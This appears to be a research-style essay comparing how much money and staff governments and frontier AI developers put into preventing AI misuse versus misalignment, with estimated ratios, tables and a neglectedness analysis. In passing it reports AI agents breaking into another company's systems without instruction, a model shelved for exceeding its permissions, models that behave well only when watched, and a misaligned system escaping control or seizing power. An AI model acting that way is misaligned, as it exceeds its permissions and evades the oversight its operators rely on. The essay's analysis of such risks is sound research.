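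The £295 million is also only new spending, so it leaves out what the UK was already spending on laboratories, vaccines and cyber defence. Established programmes can add a lot to the total, as an American example suggests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects US government networks and critical infrastructure from attack. The Trump administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by $707 million, according to MeriTalk, so the agency must have had at least that much.

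If CAISI's $11 million counts as misuse prevention and the National Science Foundation's $10 million as misalignment prevention, the two totals are almost equal, although the figures come from different years. Adding CISA's $707 million to misuse prevention makes the ratio about 72 to 1. If all of CAISI's money counted as misalignment prevention instead, the ratio would still be about 34 to 1. Adding a whole biodefence budget to the misuse side would raise it further.

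### Should these defences count?

The best reason to count measures such as disease surveillance and software repair is that they work regardless of who uses the AI or which AI they use. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a terrorist from getting help from Claude, but not from downloading another company's model and running it at home. Disease surveillance could still catch the resulting outbreak, and a hospital that has repaired its software is harder to attack with any model. Leaving such measures out would give a poor picture of how well a country is protected against AI misuse.

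However, governments would pay for much of this even without AI. Infectious diseases and ransomware were problems long before chatbots could help anyone cause them. CISA does deal with AI misuse, but its whole budget shouldn't be counted as spending on that problem, and the size of the budget doesn't show how seriously the government takes it.

This objection applies less to the new British funding. HM Treasury presents the package as protection against the risks of AI, and the laboratory, the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre are all meant to use AI. Some of the £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures might have been needed anyway, but the government probably wouldn't have announced this package without recent advances in AI.

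A fair compromise would be to count only what governments spend because of AI. This is hard to apply to an agency such as CISA, which can block an attack without knowing whether the attacker used AI. But even a small AI-related share would matter, since three percent of $707 million is about $21 million, as much as CAISI and the National Science Foundation's grants combined.

The name of a budget line isn't a reliable guide to its purpose either. NIST's $57.4 million for biotechnology in 2026 mostly supports measurements and standards for making products such as medicines and specialty chemicals, rather than biodefence. It is more reasonable to count NIST's $88.0 million for cybersecurity and privacy as spending against misuse, though protecting people's privacy isn't always a defence against attackers.

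Some of the defences that governments fund because of AI would also hinder a misaligned system, so not all of that money is for preventing misuse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any criminal telling them to. They looked for ways into a computer system, as a human hacker would, and fewer vulnerabilities would have made that harder. There is therefore a good case for treating cyber defence as shared work, as in the third row of the table.

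Biosecurity could also help against a misaligned system that tried to use a pathogen, but that threat is more speculative than a person doing so with a model's help. It therefore seems most reasonable to count the British package's biosecurity money as misuse spending and split its cyber defence money evenly between misuse and misalignment. Misuse then gets about 1.8 times as much as misalignment, though an uneven split could put the ratio anywhere from 1 to 3.6.

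Whether a government's spending appears to rise or fall can also depend on which agencies are counted. In its 2027 proposal, the Trump administration asked for $16 million more for CAISI and $707 million less for CISA. If only CAISI is counted, the administration appears to want to spend more on protecting the public from AI, but the two changes together are a proposed cut of about $690 million.

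## What ratio do the figures support, and how large is the error?

No published estimate uses a single method to measure a frontier developer's spending on preventing both misalignment and misuse. The closest estimates count different things, and several come from people or organisations with a stake in the answer.

| What it counts | Result | Date | Who measured it | Interest in the result | Separates the risks? |
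|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff worldwide | 604 FTEs | September 2025 | McAleese | None obvious | Partly, by research category |
| People working on alignment and control | About 1,000 | Undated | 80,000 Hours | Encourages people to work on the problem | Misalignment only |
| Safety staff at four developers | 373 | March 2026 | Glass.ai, for Olson | Olson's column criticises the companies | No |
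| Safety's share of Anthropic's R&D compute | 6% | July 2026 | Anthropic | Measures itself | No |
| Cost of bioweapons classifiers at Anthropic | Close to 5% of inference costs in some models | January 2026 | Amodei | Runs the company | Misuse only |
| Papers from three developers | 59 on misalignment, 2 on misuse, 19 shared | 2022–2024 | Delaney and colleagues | None obvious | Only after re-sorting |
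| Safety's share of published research | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI | 2016–2025 | Finke | Thinks the share should be very high | No |
| Anthropic's openings for work against misuse | 32 | July 2026 | Axios | None obvious | Misuse only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grants | $34.3 million | 2025 | The fund | Reports its own giving | Only after sorting recipients |
| Budget of the UK's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2026 | The institute | Reports its own budget | No |

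The ratios in earlier sections run from 30 misalignment papers for every misuse paper to 72 dollars of US public money on misuse for every dollar on misalignment. These differ by a factor of more than 2,000, which is too large for measurement error to explain. The first ratio covers only research papers, so it leaves out the staff who ban accounts. The second includes the whole budget of an agency that would exist without AI.

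Anthropic benefits if the public and regulators think it spends a lot on safety, but investors may prefer to hear that safety costs little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's close reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's 6% figure is probably not inflated, because the company uses a conservative rule for counting work with mixed benefits.

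### Does OpenAI have 15 safety staff or 200?

The count of OpenAI's safety staff depends heavily on the definition used. McAleese put its technical safety staff at 15 FTEs in September 2025, with another 10 in governance. Six months later, OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff, according to Mentat. If both figures are right, the later count exceeds the technical one by about 185 people.

The figure of 200 for OpenAI is compatible with Glass.ai's count of 254 people at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind combined. If OpenAI had 200 of them and xAI two or three, Google DeepMind would have about 51, not far above the "40+" that one of McAleese's readers suggested for its safety team. The 200 is still unsourced, though, and this rough agreement doesn't show that it is right.

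A former employee's count supports the figure of 15 as an estimate of a much narrower group. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work people do) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The numbers came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company.

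OpenAI's workforce grew by about half between the two counts, from about 3,000 to about 4,500, according to the rough figures reported earlier. If safety staff grew at the same rate, McAleese's 15 would have become 22 or 23, and growth would explain only 4% of the 185-person gap. Under the broad definition, the 200 people in March would have been about 133 in September, so growth would explain 67 of the 185, or 36%. The difference in definition, together with any counting errors, would explain the other 64% to 96%.

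Even if OpenAI had doubled its safety staff in those six months, growth would account for at most 100 of the 185. Growth could account for the whole gap only if the company had increased its safety staff thirteenfold while its workforce grew by half.

Glass.ai's broader count of OpenAI staff includes people who do shared security work and perhaps some alignment researchers whom McAleese missed. The 185 people beyond McAleese's 15 therefore can't all be treated as misuse staff, and the two counts don't support a ratio of twelve people working against misuse for each one working against misalignment.

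### A range for four developers

A rough range for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI needs low and high values for three groups of staff. The values below leave out contractors and people who train models to follow instructions as part of ordinary product development.

| Staff | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Misuse only | 100 | 250 | 600 |
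| Shared work | 100 | 170 | 300 |

The misalignment estimate starts from McAleese's figure of 85 technical FTEs at the three largest companies. The low value is 60, which excludes 25 FTEs for work on jailbreaks and evaluations. The high value is 170, double McAleese's figure, in line with the largest undercount that McAleese's reader suggested. xAI's two or three people barely affect the estimate.

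The misuse estimate starts from the 288 additional people that Glass.ai found. The low value assumes that about a third of them work only on misuse. The high value is roughly double the 288, because the companies insist that Glass.ai's count is too low. For shared work, the low value is another third of the 288, and the high value is twice the 150 engineers whom Anthropic temporarily reassigned. Each middle value is roughly the square root of the product of the low and high values, which suits guesses that could be too high or too low by some multiple.

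The next table gives the number of misuse staff per misalignment worker under each counting rule.

| Rule for shared staff | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.59 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Split them evenly | 0.68 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Count them on both sides | 0.74 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The ratio therefore ranges from about 0.6 to 10. The lowest ratio combines the high value for misalignment with the low value for misuse, and the highest does the reverse. Neither extreme is very likely, though the lowest is consistent with Glass.ai's survey, since 170, 100 and 100 add up to nearly 373.

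The developers probably employ more people to prevent misuse than to prevent misalignment, but "several times more" is harder to support. If the other two groups are at their middle values and shared staff are split evenly, a ratio of 3 would require about 470 people working only on misuse. Glass.ai found only 373 safety staff of all kinds, though 470 is possible if the companies are right that it undercounted.

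The ratio depends most on how many people work only on misuse. With shared staff's work split evenly and the other inputs at their middle values, the ratio rises from 1.0 with 100 misuse staff to 3.7 with 600. The split of shared staff's work has a smaller effect. The ratio is 1.2 if four-fifths of that work goes to preventing misalignment and 2.9 if four-fifths goes to preventing misuse. Reducing the number of misalignment staff from 170 to 60 has a smaller effect still, raising the ratio from 1.3 to 2.3.

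Counting people who train models to follow instructions as misalignment staff could reverse the result. Nobody outside the companies knows how many there are, but if there were 200 and all were counted, the middle ratio under an even split would fall from 1.8 to 0.87.

### Only catastrophic harm

Counting only staff who work on catastrophic risks removes many misuse staff but few misalignment staff. McAleese was already looking for research on the risks of advanced AI, so 60 to 170 remains a reasonable range for misalignment staff.

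The estimate for misuse staff falls to 30–150. The low value is about the number of authors on Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper, which would be very few people for four companies. The high value assumes that a quarter of the 600 misuse staff work on weapons and severe cyberattacks, while the rest deal with fraud, abusive images and similar problems. The estimate for shared staff falls to 50–200 because some security and reliability engineers work on ordinary intrusions and outages. The middle values are 100 for misalignment, 70 for misuse and 100 for shared work.

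| Rule for shared staff | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.18 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| Split them evenly | 0.28 | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| Count them on both sides | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.8 |

The full range is now about 0.2 to 2.5. If the middle values are right, misalignment has slightly more staff under every rule, but a lead this small could easily be wrong. The lead depends about equally on the number of misuse staff and on how shared staff are divided. Raising the number of misuse staff from the low to the high value multiplies the even-split ratio by 2.5, and so does giving four-fifths of the shared work to misuse instead of misalignment.

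Even the highest ratio is below 3. For developers to have several times more people working on catastrophic misuse than on misalignment, there would have to be more than 150 specialists in weapons and severe cyberattacks, or fewer than 60 misalignment researchers, across four companies.

### Money could give a different answer

A staff ratio leaves out compute, so it doesn't measure total spending. At Anthropic, the 6% share implies about $356 million of compute for safety research in the first half of 2026. The company's other known costs are smaller. Classifiers cost $119 million at the higher illustrative rate, and moving 150 engineers cost about $19 million. The 119 safety staff would cost about $30 million for the half-year, assuming $500,000 per person per year.

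Even if all $168 million of those other costs went to preventing misuse, misalignment would still get more money if it received over 74% of the research compute, with any shared compute split evenly. Misuse would get at least three times as much as misalignment only if misalignment's share were about 37% or less. If classifiers cost only $24 million, the low estimate, misalignment would need over 60% of the research compute to get more money than misuse.

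Misalignment's real share is unknown. But two of the three examples of safety work in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) are mostly about misalignment, so a share as low as 37% would be surprising unless most of the compute went to evaluations or to misuse research that the article doesn't mention.

Anthropic could therefore employ more people to prevent misuse and still spend more on preventing misalignment. But these sums omit its permanent security costs, except those Glass.ai found, and the cost of any contractors who review flagged conversations. If either omitted cost is large enough, Anthropic could be spending more on misuse. The sums also cover only one company, which may not be typical.

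### What about sales that a company gives up?

None of these figures includes revenue that a developer loses by holding back a model. OpenAI made two such decisions in September 2026, one mainly about misalignment and the other mainly about misuse. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Axios reported that OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

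The first gap was short. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Customers waited about three to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

The cost of such a wait depends on how much the model would have added to sales. Zvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised such a company's sales by 5%, withholding it would cost about $65 million a week, or $175 million to $450 million over the whole gap. For comparison, Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The 5% is invented, and OpenAI's sales may have depended on its new model much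 more or much less.

A loss within that range would change the ratio considerably. Suppose a developer spends $260 million on each risk in half a year and then loses $300 million in sales. The ratio of misuse costs to misalignment costs would fall from 1 to 0.46 if it lost the sales by shelving a misaligned model, or rise to 2.2 if it lost them by restricting hacking abilities. If it did both and lost $300 million each time, the ratio would still be 1, but the developer's total cost would more than double.

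Any revenue Anthropic gave up by keeping Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026 would also count towards preventing misuse. Zvi's *AI #163* put the company's annualized revenue at $30 billion at the time, so each 1% that a public release would have added to sales was worth about $25 million a month.

Lost sales are still difficult to treat as a safety cost. Some customers will buy the next model a few weeks later, so part of the revenue is only delayed. The company may also have had other reasons to wait, such as fear of lawsuits or an embarrassing launch.

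The stronger reason to keep forgone revenue separate is that it shows how much a company will sacrifice to avoid a risk but doesn't pay for researchers, experiments or classifiers. A developer that shelves a model and spends nothing on fixing it has made a costly decision without doing any work on misalignment. A ratio meant to compare the work done on each risk should therefore exclude forgone revenue, with that figure reported alongside.

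### Which disclosure would help most?

The most useful disclosure would be a count of staff by the purpose of their work, with misuse-only staff reported separately and divided into ordinary and catastrophic harm. If the four developers disclosed only that 250 people worked solely on misuse, the range for the ratio, with shared work split evenly, would narrow from 0.68–5.9 to 1.25–2.7. If they disclosed only that 100 people worked solely on misalignment, the range would be 1.0–4.3. Disclosing only that 170 people did shared work would help least, leaving a range of 0.73–4.7.

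Job titles wouldn't be enough, because many people divide their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and third parties track how researchers allocate their time, among other measures. Its purpose is to show how far AI has taken over AI research and whether safety keeps pace, but the same records could separate work on misalignment from work on misuse. Companies would also have to record the time of investigators, policy writers and security engineers, who don't count as researchers and account for most of the uncertainty.

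If companies disclosed how they use compute, that would fill the other large gap. The format that Dean and Larsen propose has a separate line for safeguard classifiers, which they define as monitors that check for misuse. In their hypothetical example, classifiers use 4% of a company's compute, and R&D that doesn't advance capabilities uses another 4%. The company would use equal compute on the two risks if all of that R&D were about misalignment, but three times as much on misuse as on misalignment if half of it were about misuse. The format would need one more line to show how that R&D is split.

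With that line, outsiders could estimate amounts as well as percentages. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) use for research and inference. Multiplying a developer's published share for each risk by Epoch AI's total for that developer would give amounts that can be compared across companies of different sizes.

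No law or agreement in force in 2026 seems to require companies to report these compute figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies begin by adding them to the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. This implies that SB 53 doesn't already require the figures. Dean and Larsen want them moved as soon as possible into financial filings or regulations with real penalties for misreporting.

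Other state laws deal with safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin writes that Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring all three, and that it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Such a law would probably also make it harder for a state to require a breakdown of safety spending.

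The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor could check how a company divides its staff or compute between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, but the accord, as reported, does not require the company to publish that split.

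Anthropic has come closest to doing so voluntarily. It plans to publish its measures regularly, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. To produce the 6% figure, the company must already have divided its research compute into safety and capability. If it also divided the safety compute into misalignment, misuse and shared work, and published the result, outsiders would have the first measured split from any frontier developer.

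## Does a smaller budget mean that misalignment is more neglected?

If misalignment has the smaller budget, researchers have probably left more of the easy ways to prevent it untried. But how much good an extra dollar does also depends on how much harm is at stake and how hard that harm is to prevent, so even an exact ratio of misuse spending to misalignment spending wouldn't show where the dollar would do more good.

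### What does "neglected" mean?

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the value of extra work on a problem into three factors, using a method that Coefficient Giving first devised. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars the problem already gets. Many writers call the first two importance and tractability. *Against neglectedness*, an essay arguing that 80,000 Hours gives the third factor too much weight, writes all three as fractions:

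good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The existing budget appears in the last fraction. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a problem that gets $100 million, but only a third of a percent for one that gets $300 million.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, reached nearly the same formula without setting out to. He estimated that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, an extra dollar of research on it produces a benefit of *kB/z*, where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, *z* is the total spent on the problem so far, and *k* is its tractability.

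In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt said he preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because some people call a problem neglected when they mean it deserves more resources. If "neglected" only means uncrowded, a smaller budget makes misalignment more neglected by definition, but it doesn't follow that misalignment deserves the next dollar. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that a small budget is a good sign only if other funders have bad reasons for staying away, such as caring too little about future generations.

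### What is a threefold difference in money worth?

The formula becomes simpler if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If *s* is the stakes, *t* the tractability and *R* the resources so far, total progress is worth *s* × *t* × log *R*. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve:

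value of one more dollar = *s* × *t* ÷ *R*

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic in fields with many different problems, because people solve the easier ones first. One of his examples is drug research, where US spending has grown exponentially while new drugs have arrived at a roughly steady pace.

Suppose funders spend $300 million a year on preventing misuse and $100 million on preventing misalignment. If the stakes and tractability are equal, the next dollar does three times as much good on misalignment as on misuse. The table shows how much of each problem an extra $10 million would solve.

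| Assumption | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the budget solves 10% of either problem | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Doubling solves 10% of misalignment but 30% of misuse | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Misalignment's advantage therefore disappears if misuse is three times as tractable, if it is equally tractable but has three times as much harm at stake, or if it has twice as much harm at stake and is 1.5 times as tractable. If misalignment instead has twice as much harm at stake, its advantage doubles from threefold to sixfold.

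A threefold difference in tractability would not be unusual. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for the range in its title, and on the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, the most solvable problems score 10,000 times higher than the least solvable. Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability usually matters less than that. In his model, *k* is *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is spending so far and *p* is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches *y*. Thinking that a solution might take 10,000 times the work done so far, instead of 100 times, only halves *k*. But *k* is proportional to *p*, so if people have a 90% chance of finding adequate defences against misuse and a 30% chance of solving misalignment with the same multiple of past work, *k* is three times higher for misuse, which cancels misalignment's threefold advantage.

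This weakens the popular argument that misalignment deserves spare money because nobody knows how to solve it. A lack of known solutions may mean that much of the danger remains, which raises the stakes, but it also tends to make the next dollar less likely to help.

The stakes and the budget must also describe the same problem, as 80,000 Hours points out. If $200 million of the $300 million for misuse goes to preventing spam and fraud, comparing the stakes of an engineered pandemic with the full $300 million will underrate work on catastrophic misuse. The comparable budget is then $100 million, the same as for misalignment. The staff estimates for the four developers also depend on which harms are counted, with about 0.6 to 10 misuse workers per misalignment worker for all harms but only 0.2 to 2.5 for catastrophic ones. At 0.2, the argument from a smaller budget favors work on catastrophic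 misuse.

Misalignment's advantage can also shrink because Cotton-Barratt's original formula uses total past spending, and this year's budgets can be a poor guide to that total. Suppose misalignment spending has long grown by 20% a year and misuse spending by 60%. The totals so far would be $600 million and $800 million, and misalignment's advantage would be 1.3 instead of the 3 calculated from this year's budgets. These growth rates are invented, but they show why a field that has recently expanded may be less crowded than its budget suggests.

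Returns in a young field may also not be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study suggesting that progress in new fields grows with the square root of the number of contributors, though he doubts whether it measured progress well. With square-root returns, if one field has three times the money of another, an extra dollar achieves only about 1.7 times as much in the smaller field.

### Will companies pay for alignment anyway?

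Customers want models that do as they ask, so developers have a commercial reason to fund some alignment research even without donors. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a company can charge users more for an AI that serves them well, even if this weakens its protection against misuse. If a donor pays for alignment research that a company has a commercial reason to fund, the company may spend less on it.

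Cotton-Barratt's formula for problems with several funders leaves out this response because he assumes that other funders won't change their plans. He accepts that this assumption could be wrong, since new money can attract other funding or displace it. In the example above, misalignment's threefold advantage would disappear if companies withdrew about 67 cents from misalignment work for every dollar that donors gave to it and left their misuse spending unchanged.

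But customers mostly press companies to fix faults they can see. Someone whose coding agent deletes the wrong files will complain or switch to a competitor. They can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched. The papers that Delaney and colleagues counted fit this explanation, since the largest category was human feedback and none of the papers were about controlling untrusted systems.

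Fixing the visible faults may do little about the hidden ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite research in which small amounts of further training undid behaviour learned from earlier training on feedback. They compare such behaviour to "a shallow behavioral gloss" and wouldn't trust it where the stakes are high.

Hidden faults sometimes give a company a financial reason to fix them, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That reason is weaker for faults that would appear only in much more capable systems several years from now.

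Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, because it can bring them bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Donations to prevent either misuse or misalignment could therefore displace company money. This reduces misalignment's advantage only if companies would replace more of the donated money for misalignment than for misuse, which they probably wouldn't do for research on hidden faults.

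### Who else is already working against misuse?

A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot still has to avoid the police, buy materials and get past a country's disease surveillance. Courts can also make a company pay damages if its negligence helped him. Counting these defences makes misuse look much less neglected, as it did in the comparison of government budgets.

Suppose that society spends another $600 million on defences that limit AI misuse. Misuse then gets $900 million, nine times the $100 million spent on misalignment. But suppose half of the extra money goes to defences that would also hinder a misaligned system, such as software repairs. If that half is counted in full towards both totals, misalignment gets $400 million and the ratio falls to 2.25.

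By contrast, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people consciously trying to solve the problem, and lowers the solvability score if others are doing much of the work indirectly. One of its examples is ageing, where most progress has probably come from biomedical research with other aims. Under this method, the misuse budget would stay at $300 million, but we would assume that doubling it would solve less of the problem. Either method can work, but using both would count indirect work, such as policing, twice.

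Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover by a misaligned system. Whether people misuse AI depends on their motives, their access to it, their other resources and who is watching them. A system powerful enough to disempower humanity could, by assumption, ignore such constraints. If AI systems instead gained control gradually, strong institutions would help against misalignment too.

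Some legal measures reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list clearer liability for harm, compulsory risk assessments by outsiders and checks on who is buying computing power. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful whether the harm would come from a customer or the model itself, so the courts shouldn't count only as a defence against misuse.

The police also don't protect against every kind of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the possibility that the developers of a powerful AI system, or a government that coerces them, will use it to dominate everyone else. The police may be little help if they answer to that government. Existing defences are therefore a good reason to regard fraud or amateur bioterrorism as less neglected, but not an attempt to seize power with AI.

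### Is money what misalignment research lacks?

A smaller budget is less of a reason to donate if researchers can't use more money. A donor could triple the budget in a week, but it takes years to train an experienced researcher, and researchers can't produce good ideas on demand. Cotton-Barratt similarly notes that, in research generally, labour is less flexible than money.

The comparison can come out differently for donors and for people choosing a career, because the formula can be applied to hours of research as well as to dollars. Suppose misalignment has $100 million and 100 researchers, while misuse has $300 million and 600 researchers. Misalignment gets a third of the money but has twice as much per researcher, so an extra researcher working on misalignment could be worth a lot even if an extra dollar isn't. Headcounts are then a better guide for people choosing a career, and budgets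 for donors.

The evidence is mixed on whether money or good projects are scarcer. Coefficient Giving wanted to create organisations that could use more money later, which suggests that there weren't enough good places to send it. But Grantmaking.ai funded fewer than one in ten of its applicants, so plenty of people seem to want to do the work, though it isn't clear how many of the rejected proposals were good.

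Money can relieve a shortage of people if it pays for training, which MATS and BlueDot Impact already provide. It can also pay for research by AI agents, which need compute instead of years of education. But neither approach quickly fixes a shortage of ideas, especially on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically.

A lack of promising ideas can be a reason to explore. 80,000 Hours argues that if few people have tried a problem, early work is valuable partly because it may show that the problem is easier than everyone thought. Cotton-Barratt suggests that returns may be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field. His example is the first book on superintelligence, which mattered much more than the hundred-and-first would. A donor who accepts this would do better to make small grants for unusual ideas than to enlarge the biggest teams.

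Another difficulty is that the formula counts partial solutions as valuable. Halving the number of terrorist attacks would clearly help, but it is less clear that half a solution to misalignment would help if a single very capable system escaping control were enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, additional money would be valuable only if it made a complete solution more likely, and a small budget could mean that the field is still too far from one for a modest donation to matter.

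### Would the counted work prevent a catastrophe?

Some critics think the totals for misalignment are too high because most of the work they include would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is an obvious candidate for exclusion. If only $10 million of the $100 million were relevant, the budget for misuse would be 30 times as large, which would make misalignment look more neglected.

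But the misuse budget needs the same scrutiny. If only a tenth of the $300 million deals with catastrophic misuse, the totals are $30 million for misuse and $10 million for misalignment, and the ratio is 3 again. If the relevant share is a fifth for misalignment and a tenth for misuse, the ratio is 1.5. Critics would have to show that a larger share of the work is irrelevant in misalignment budgets than in misuse budgets. The staff estimates suggest the opposite, because most of the misuse staff at the four developers probably deal with ordinary harm.

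Funders may also divide new money the way they divided the old. If so, counting only the relevant share of the $100 million doesn't change the value of the next dollar. If that share is *q*, the relevant budget is *q* × $100 million, and a relevant dollar is worth 1/*q* times as much as under the simple formula. But only *q* of each new dollar is relevant, so the two effects cancel.

The criticism therefore matters most to a donor who can tell useful work from the rest. Such a donor gets the full tenfold benefit by giving only to the neglected tenth, but gets none of it by giving to the field in general. If the critics mean that no known method could work, they are saying that the tractability of misalignment is close to zero, in which case a small budget is no reason to give more. Cotton-Barratt's example of such a problem is building a perpetual motion machine, which would be wonderful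 to have but which almost nobody is working on.

### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that money spent on one risk often changes the other, which the comparison so far has assumed it doesn't. They consider artificial general intelligence that is better than people at almost all mental work. It may try to take power from humanity if its goals are wrong, because power is useful for almost any goal. But if its goals match those of a small group, that group may gain enough power to dominate everyone else.

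The most ambitious kinds of misuse may require a fairly well-aligned system. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing its own aims. Research that makes AI systems predictable and obedient also removes this obstacle for him. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method of training models with AI feedback based on written principles, acknowledges that the method could also make harmful systems easier to train.

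How much a technique helps a malicious person depends partly on who can use it. Anyone who can talk to a model can try a jailbreak, but retraining it with human feedback requires at least permission to adjust it. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and can make it more or less honest, but it requires access to the model's internals. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill can use all of these methods.

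Conversely, work to make an AI system resist misuse could make misalignment more dangerous. A system with very stable goals would be hard for a criminal to redirect, but it would be equally hard for its developers to correct if those goals were wrong.

In the threefold example, suppose that an extra $1 million prevents 3 units of expected harm if it goes to misalignment and 1 unit if it goes to misuse. If the alignment research also adds 1 unit of expected harm from misuse, its net benefit is 2 units, which is still more than 1. Spending the money on misuse would do more good only if the alignment research added more than 2 units. Nobody has measured the real effect, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. They examine only a few techniques and don't regard the conflict as a sufficient reason to stop alignment research.

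Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that some work can avoid the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. Robustness research, for example, doesn't give anyone a new way to steer a system. Measures that slow a race between developers should reduce both risks. If they are right, there is a good case for spending more on work that helps with both, and successful alignment research makes spending on misuse prevention more valuable, because there would be more dangerous uses to prevent.

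### What might extra safety compute buy?

An economic model by Li Gan of Texas A&M University quantifies the benefit of moving compute into safety research. Gan treats the danger as loss of human control and interprets this as misalignment. The model's probabilities show what follows from a set of assumptions and are not estimates. Most of the important assumptions come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

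In the baseline, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, and the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 75%. The 5% for safety is slightly higher than the roughly 4% of Anthropic's compute bill that may go to safety.

Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger at every later moment:

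danger per month = (danger at the current level of capability + danger from advancing further) × e^(−*S*)

Gan assumes that half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

He then lets the company take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If safety's share is the same throughout, it can be 14.8% instead of 5%. Learning becomes about 36% faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

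The fall to 51% depends on using the extra compute early. Safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share returns to 5% halfway along the model's scale of capability. Early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead, and using the compute early takes less from customers because the company has fewer chips and weaker AI models at that stage. Customers give up the same total value of services as they would if the share stayed constant, so the further drop of almost 7 percentage points comes entirely from timing.

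Larger sacrifices by customers buy progressively less:

| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe, constant safety share | Chance of catastrophe, more safety early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 31% | 30% |

With early spending, the first 11.5% of services produces a reduction of 24 percentage points, or about 2 points per 1%. The last step in the table produces a reduction of about 0.2 points per 1%. The same diminishing returns make a small budget attractive in the neglectedness formula, but Gan assumes them by choosing the square root, so the table isn't independent evidence for them.

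Gan also assumes that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the initial level of capability to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is another judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan chose to treat as the result of such a pause. If a year of safety research would reduce the risk by much less, so would the extra compute.

The reduction in percentage points depends just as much on the starting risk, which nobody knows. If that risk is 25%, the same early spending reduces it to 14%, a drop of 11 points instead of 24. If it is 5%, the spending reduces it to 2.6%. In each case, the spending roughly halves the risk.

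The best source of extra safety compute could also change. In the baseline, it should come from compute that serves customers, because slowing capability research would delay the better services that they receive later. If capability research uses more than about 64% of all compute, the extra should come from capability research instead. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that includes safety research, internal use and free access, so capability research may have used less than 64%.

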